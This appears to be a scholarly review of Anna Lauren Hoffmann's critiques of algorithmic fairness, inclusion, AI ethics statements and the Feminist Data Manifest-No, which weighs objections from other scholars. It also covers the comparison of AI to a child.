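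One of Hoffmann's cases is the dating app Tinder, which added more gender options in 2016 after reports that transgender users were facing harassment and exclusion. The company advertised the change with the hashtag #AllTypesAllSwipes. Hoffmann accepts that finer controls can reduce harm for individuals, but she objects that they leave transgender users to manage their own safety without making Tinder more accountable to them. To be recognized, a user must also become one of the "types" that the system can process. Her point about accountability seems right, but a transgender woman who gets fewer abusive messages still benefits, and she may reasonably not want to wait for a deeper change.

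Facial recognition is a better example for the argument. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial systems made more errors on darker faces. Microsoft announced improvements, and IBM released a large set of faces balanced by skin tone, gender and age. In another case, low-wage workers secretly photographed homeless people and students to make a dataset more diverse. A system that recognises Black faces more accurately is fairer in one sense, but it also helps the police watch Black neighbourhoods, so inclusion does not benefit people who object to that surveillance.

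Later events complicate the claim that inclusion weakens resistance. In June 2020, during the protests over police violence, IBM said it would stop work on facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell it to the police. Hoffmann noted these announcements while revising the article and thought their long-term meaning was unclear. Two years of talk about inclusive datasets had evidently not prevented these decisions. But the companies made them amid mass protest, the kind of politics she says inclusion displaces. She chose her documents to show how widely companies and researchers use the language of inclusion, and they cannot establish how that language affects opponents. Narayanan observes that many scholars believe small improvements hold back deeper reform, and that this belief is hard to test.

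Hoffmann's use of the word "violence" is also open to question. Her article discusses genocide, a body scanner and an advertising campaign within a few pages, and a reader may feel that the word no longer distinguishes anything. She argues that these things are connected, and quotes the peace researcher Johan Galtung, who wrote that some ideas make violence "look, even feel, right—or at least not wrong". But something can help to cause violence without being violence. This objection is strongest against "discursive violence", where the harm depends on what listeners go on to accept, and has little force against the censuses. Hoffmann says that she does not mean to play down physical and economic harm, but her terms don't indicate severity, so anyone who uses them has to say separately how bad a given case is.

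### Alternatives to fairness

*Where fairness fails* recommends attention to institutions, to how advantage arises and to how data helps shape social norms, but it gives engineers no procedure to follow. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, cites Hoffmann's three limits and tries to build a method that avoids them.

Green starts with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants in Florida who were not arrested again within two years, Black people were 1.9 times as likely as white people to have been labeled "high risk". The developer replied that Black and white defendants with that label were similarly likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that an imperfect predictor cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Green thinks the dispute is too narrow.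 Even with a perfect predictor, a larger share of Black defendants would be jailed before trial, because discrimination has exposed them to conditions that produce crime.

Green's "substantive algorithmic fairness" has three steps. Reformers first ask whether the disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. If neither is true, ordinary fairness measures will do. Otherwise, they look for reforms that reduce the disparity itself, such as better access to housing and education, or that reduce the harm a bad score does, such as offering high-risk defendants support instead of detention. They ask whether an algorithm would help only after identifying such reforms. Some US states, for instance, use software to clear old criminal records faster. Green admits that he provides no precise roadmap, and much of his programme is beyond a software team's power. Still,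 it gives that team a reason to work on clearing records before tuning another risk score.

The sociologist Jenny Davis and her co-authors want to replace fairness as the goal. Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue in *Algorithmic reparation* that computational fixes cannot deal with inequalities that are built into society. According to Tech Policy Press' *Getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems*, they criticize the field for assuming that society is a meritocracy disturbed only by human prejudice and poor statistics. They propose designing algorithms that identify and undo existing harms, an idea that Davis and Williams (2026) develop at book length in *The Injustice of Fairness*.

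Reparation gives designers a clearer aim than Hoffmann does, but it faces a legal obstacle in the United States, where, Green notes, openly setting different risk thresholds for Black and white defendants would often be unlawful. It also leaves open how much repair is enough. In 2016 an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the company's approach was unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities, but he doubts that scholars can work out how much of a country's past injustice one retailer should correct. He would leave that to democratic politics, though he notes that redistribution remains unpopular with Americans.

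## AI ethics statements, refusal and the image of AI as a child

Companies accused of harm also appointed ethicists, set up advisory boards and published statements of principle. Hoffmann was sceptical of such measures early on. Don Heider, of the Center for Digital Ethics and Policy at Loyola University Chicago, had called on Facebook and other social media companies to hire chief ethicists. She replied in *Slate* in 2017 with the essay "Facebook doesn't need a Chief Ethics Officer".

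According to the Center for Digital Ethics and Policy's *Facebook is a media company, but what's a media company?* (2018), Hoffmann objected to the idea that an internal ethics team could be "a panacea for all possible ethical problems". She said people who held this idea overlooked the dissenting employees and outside advocates already working on those problems. She also thought it naive to expect an internal process to resist commercial and political pressure to keep things as they were.

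These are reasons not to expect much of an ethics officer, but they don't show that Facebook was better off without one. A dissenting engineer might have found it easier to complain to a senior colleague whose job was to listen. Commercial pressure is the more serious problem, because an officer who reports to the chief executive can be overruled whenever their advice would cost the company money.

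### Seven statements about ethical AI

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Daniel Greene, Hoffmann and Luke Stark examined public statements by companies, researchers and campaigners about ethical AI. Greene was at the University of Maryland, and Stark worked for Microsoft, which belonged to one of the groups they criticised. They used frame analysis, the study of what a text emphasises and leaves out, and how this makes some problems and solutions seem like common sense. If a newspaper blames road deaths on careless drivers, for example, its readers will think about driving tests and may never consider the layout of the junction.

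They were looking for what the sociologist Gabriel Abend calls a "moral background", the assumptions about what ethics is and how it works that underlie particular moral claims. For example, two people may disagree about whether the police should use a certain program while both assume that a panel of experts should decide. Abend would count that shared assumption as part of the background.

The sample consisted of seven prominent statements dating from December 2015 to May 2018. Three came from industry: the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Google and Facebook; OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company; and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras and had just set up an ethics board. Academics were prominent in the Montreal Declaration and in FATML, a research community concerned with fairness and accountability in machine learning. Amnesty International and other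 human rights groups drafted the Toronto Declaration. The seventh statement came from the Center for Humane Technology, where former technology workers campaign against addictive design.

Greene labelled passages by topic and refined the labels as he went. For example, he labelled mentions of academic credentials "expertise", then later divided that label into technical, legal and other kinds. Hoffmann and Stark reviewed the results and looked for differences between the statements, and some passages were relabelled. The three identified seven themes.

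All the statements treat AI as a concern for the whole of humanity and expect someone to measure its effects objectively, but they leave most of the judging to experts. The Partnership, for example, planned to take guidance from experts and to hear the concerns of "other stakeholders", which Greene and colleagues sum up as "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." Wide consultation then serves as proof of good ethics, even where the people consulted have little power to change anything. Greene and colleagues use "machine translation" to mean the demand that AI systems explain themselves, which includes the machines in the consultation too.

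The statements also present AI as inevitable, yet shaped by human values. That leaves experts to design it well and everyone else to adapt. Business decisions get much less scrutiny than design decisions. The Montreal Declaration asked about the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies, but the principle it drew from that question was about developing AI that promotes justice. The Center for Humane Technology attacked the business of capturing attention, then mostly proposed design changes, many of which Facebook and Google had already adopted.

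Greene and colleagues conclude that the statements offer only "better building", because none presents "not building" as an alternative. Their own evidence shows that this is slightly too strong. The Toronto Declaration asks companies to "consider not deploying" a system when the risk of discrimination is too high, and the Partnership opposed technologies that would violate human rights or international conventions. But a duty to "consider" not deploying a system is weak, because a company can meet it and still deploy the system.

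They also describe OpenAI's charter as a plan to collaborate with "value-aligned, safety-conscious" projects in the near term, but miss that its promise was conditional. If such a project came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Documents of this kind rarely include a commitment to give up one's own project. But OpenAI would give it up only so that somebody else could finish building the same kind of AI, so the example fits the paper's argument about inevitability.

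### What the statements are worth

Seven documents are enough to show that influential groups shared an outlook, and finding it in both Amnesty International and Axon is more telling than finding it in seven companies would be. But seven documents can't show how common the outlook was. The paper gives no rule for choosing these seven from the statements in circulation, and it doesn't report whether a second reader, working alone, would have labelled the passages the same way. Public documents also can't show what their signatories did afterwards.

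The sample also closed a month too soon to include Google's AI principles, which the company published in June 2018 after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons. Greene and colleagues mention the principles only as a sign that such statements were still appearing, but the list is a clear counterexample to the idea that corporate ethics leaves no room for deciding not to build something. Google dropped the list in February 2025, however, much as Hoffmann's essay on Facebook would lead one to expect.

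There is still a reasonable case for such statements. Because Google had published its list, employees and reporters could point to the missing words when the company abandoned it. FATML's principles rule out "the algorithm did it" as an excuse, which helps someone a bank has wrongly refused a loan. Even Greene and his co-authors call it "no small concession" for the drafters to accept that designers build values into technology, given how often Silicon Valley has called its tools neutral. Some harms do come from bad design, such as when body scanners flag transgender travellers.

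Axon's later history supports both sides. The company's chief executive had said the ethics board would have no veto. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser, although most of the board had opposed even a trial, and nine members resigned. Axon then paused the project. The board's influence depended on Axon's willingness to take its advice, and members who were ignored could only resign publicly.

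Greene and colleagues worried most that companies would adopt the critics' language and change its meaning. Hoffmann developed this concern a year later in her argument about inclusion as discursive violence. Researchers had studied the values in technical design for decades, often with social justice as an explicit aim. The new statements used similar methods but often left out that aim. The paper contrasts them with #TechWontBuildIt, a campaign against companies that build software for war or immigrant detention.

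### Metaphors and the Manifest-No

Hoffmann and Stark also wrote a 2019 article, "Data Is the New What?", about popular metaphors for data and professional ethics. They followed it with a piece in *Quartz* headlined "The language we use to describe data can also help us fix its problems". The headline is more hopeful than most of Hoffmann's writing on discourse. If calling data "oil" encourages extraction, a different comparison might encourage people to treat it differently. For instance, someone who thinks of a medical record as part of the patient will probably ask permission before using it.

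In the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, from the same year, Hoffmann and her co-authors try out replacements of this kind. They reject the mining and extraction of data and commit to treating it as "a resource to be cared for and cultivated". This farming metaphor is gentler than mining, but it still leaves room for someone to own the data and sell it. Elsewhere they describe data as always attached to bodies, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a resource of any kind.

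The document came out of a workshop at the University of Michigan in August 2019. Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO* that Marika Cifor and Patricia Garcia brought together ten scholars, many of them from information schools, who decided to write it after discussing each other's research. The other eight were T. L. Cowan, Jas Rault, Tonia Sutherland, Anita Say Chan, Jennifer Rode, Niloufar Salehi, Lisa Nakamura and Hoffmann. Each of its 32 points pairs a refusal with a commitment.

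Refusal here means that some data should not be collected and some systems should not be built, however well designed. Rault takes the idea from Indigenous scholars, especially Audra Simpson, for whom it includes a community's right to limit what outsiders may learn about it. Rault accepts that this conflicts with the ideal of open data.

In one of the 32 points, the ten reject "phony 'ethics'" that let the people who create systems escape responsibility, a criticism close to the complaint about values statements. In another, they demand that "no" be a real option in every online interaction. They add that not everyone can refuse safely, as when a benefits office takes applications only through a website that tracks its visitors. In a third, they reject "damage centered" research, the scholar Eve Tuck's term for studies that repeatedly document a community's suffering, and commit instead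 to research that helps people thrive.

### When people need the data

Refusal is hardest to defend where missing data also does harm. Sutherland and colleagues describe a case close to this. Aamjiwnaang First Nation lies beside the refineries of Ontario's "Chemical Valley", and residents who blame pollution for an illness would ordinarily have to prove it with their own medical histories. In 2019 a University of Toronto laboratory designed an app, Pollution Reporter, to spare them this. The app connects health harms to particular pollutants and companies, and it collects no data about its users. Two of the laboratory's leaders, Vanessa Gray and Beze Gray, belong to the community, and another, Michelle Murphy, wrote one of the books that Hoffmann assigned to her students in 2020.

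The designers refused data about residents and used data about refineries instead, so their refusal did not leave anybody ignorant. But an app like this presumably depends on earlier research into how the chemicals affect people, which required collecting health data. Some of the best-known evidence about Aamjiwnaang also comes from counting people. In 2005 Constanze Mackenzie, Ada Lockridge and Margaret Keith reported that the share of boys among the community's newborn babies had fallen sharply since the early 1990s. They could not establish the cause, but residents now had a figure to present to officials.

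The Manifest-No allows research like theirs. Lockridge belongs to the community, and the ten scholars commit to working "with and for minoritized people" by consent. ProPublica's investigation of the COMPAS risk scores is a harder case, because the journalists used public records on thousands of Florida defendants and presumably did not ask each for permission. Read strictly, the refusal of "work about minoritized people" would have ruled out the investigation and its evidence of racial disparity.

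People in the same community may also disagree about whether to provide data. If many of the sickest residents decline to answer a health survey, the area will look healthier than it is, and neighbours who wanted evidence will lose it. The Manifest-No has no rule for such disputes. Its commitments are much more useful for setting conditions on who controls a study and who benefits from it than for deciding whether anyone should collect the data.

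Keyes and Creel (2022) raise a different objection in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*. They argue that feminist critics of AI critique existing systems more often than they build new ones, and that even work that calls for creation, including the Manifest-No, rarely imagines what a feminist algorithmic system would be. This fairly describes the Manifest-No, which commits to "new data futures" without designing one. The objection has less force against people who think a particular system shouldn't exist, since they don't have to propose a better version of it.

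Hoffmann took up the failings of her own side in "Even when you are a solution you are a problem ...", a 2021 essay for the journal *Global Perspectives*. The title suggests that feminist data ethics can become part of what it sets out to correct. The Manifest-No offers an example of how that might happen. It describes universities and industry as "ethically compromised spaces" and commits to entering them to subvert them, a reason that an ethics officer at Facebook could also give for taking the job.

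The document is still in use among its authors' colleagues. In 2025 Hoffmann took part in a session on its "reverberations" at the Seattle meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science.

### AI as a child

Hoffmann's recent talks concern another comparison, between AI and a child. It dates back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing suggested that engineers might do better to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it than to build an adult mind directly. According to MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks people who made conscious machines would owe them roughly what parents owe their children, which is more than they owe human strangers.

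UW iSchool lists two of Hoffmann's talks on the theme. She presented "Bringing Up Bot: Child, Potential, and the Domesticated Subject of AI Ethics" at a 2023 conference in Honolulu. In 2025 she gave the annual lecture of Arizona State University's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding a Baby". The lecture's title plays on a 1993 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". Winner complained that sociologists had become good at explaining how people make a technology but had lost interest in how it affects everyone else.

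Neither talk appears to have a published abstract or recording, and Hoffmann's conclusions aren't clear from the titles. Comparing AI to a child can help or burden a company. People forgive children for mistakes they would not accept from a product, so a firm whose chatbot gives dangerous advice may gain from the idea that the system is still growing up. But parents also answer for what their children do. Schwitzgebel uses the comparison to argue that makers have more duties to the machine, whereas Hoffmann's earlier work is about what makers owe to the people their systems affect.

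No title listed on Hoffmann's university profile mentions AI alignment or the risk of human extinction, and we can't infer her views on either from the list.

Her latest listed publication is "What Do We Learn About AI If We Ask a Lesbian Feminist?" (2025), a four-page piece written with Cifor for "Lesbian Studies, Now", a special issue of the journal *Signs*. In the call for papers, the issue's editors asked what lesbian feminism can do at present and whether "lesbian" is best understood as an identity, a politics or a method of analysis. They also acknowledged the common criticism that lesbian separatism failed because of its whiteness and its fixed ideas about gender. Cifor and Hoffmann chose to write about AI, although none of the editors' questions concerned it.
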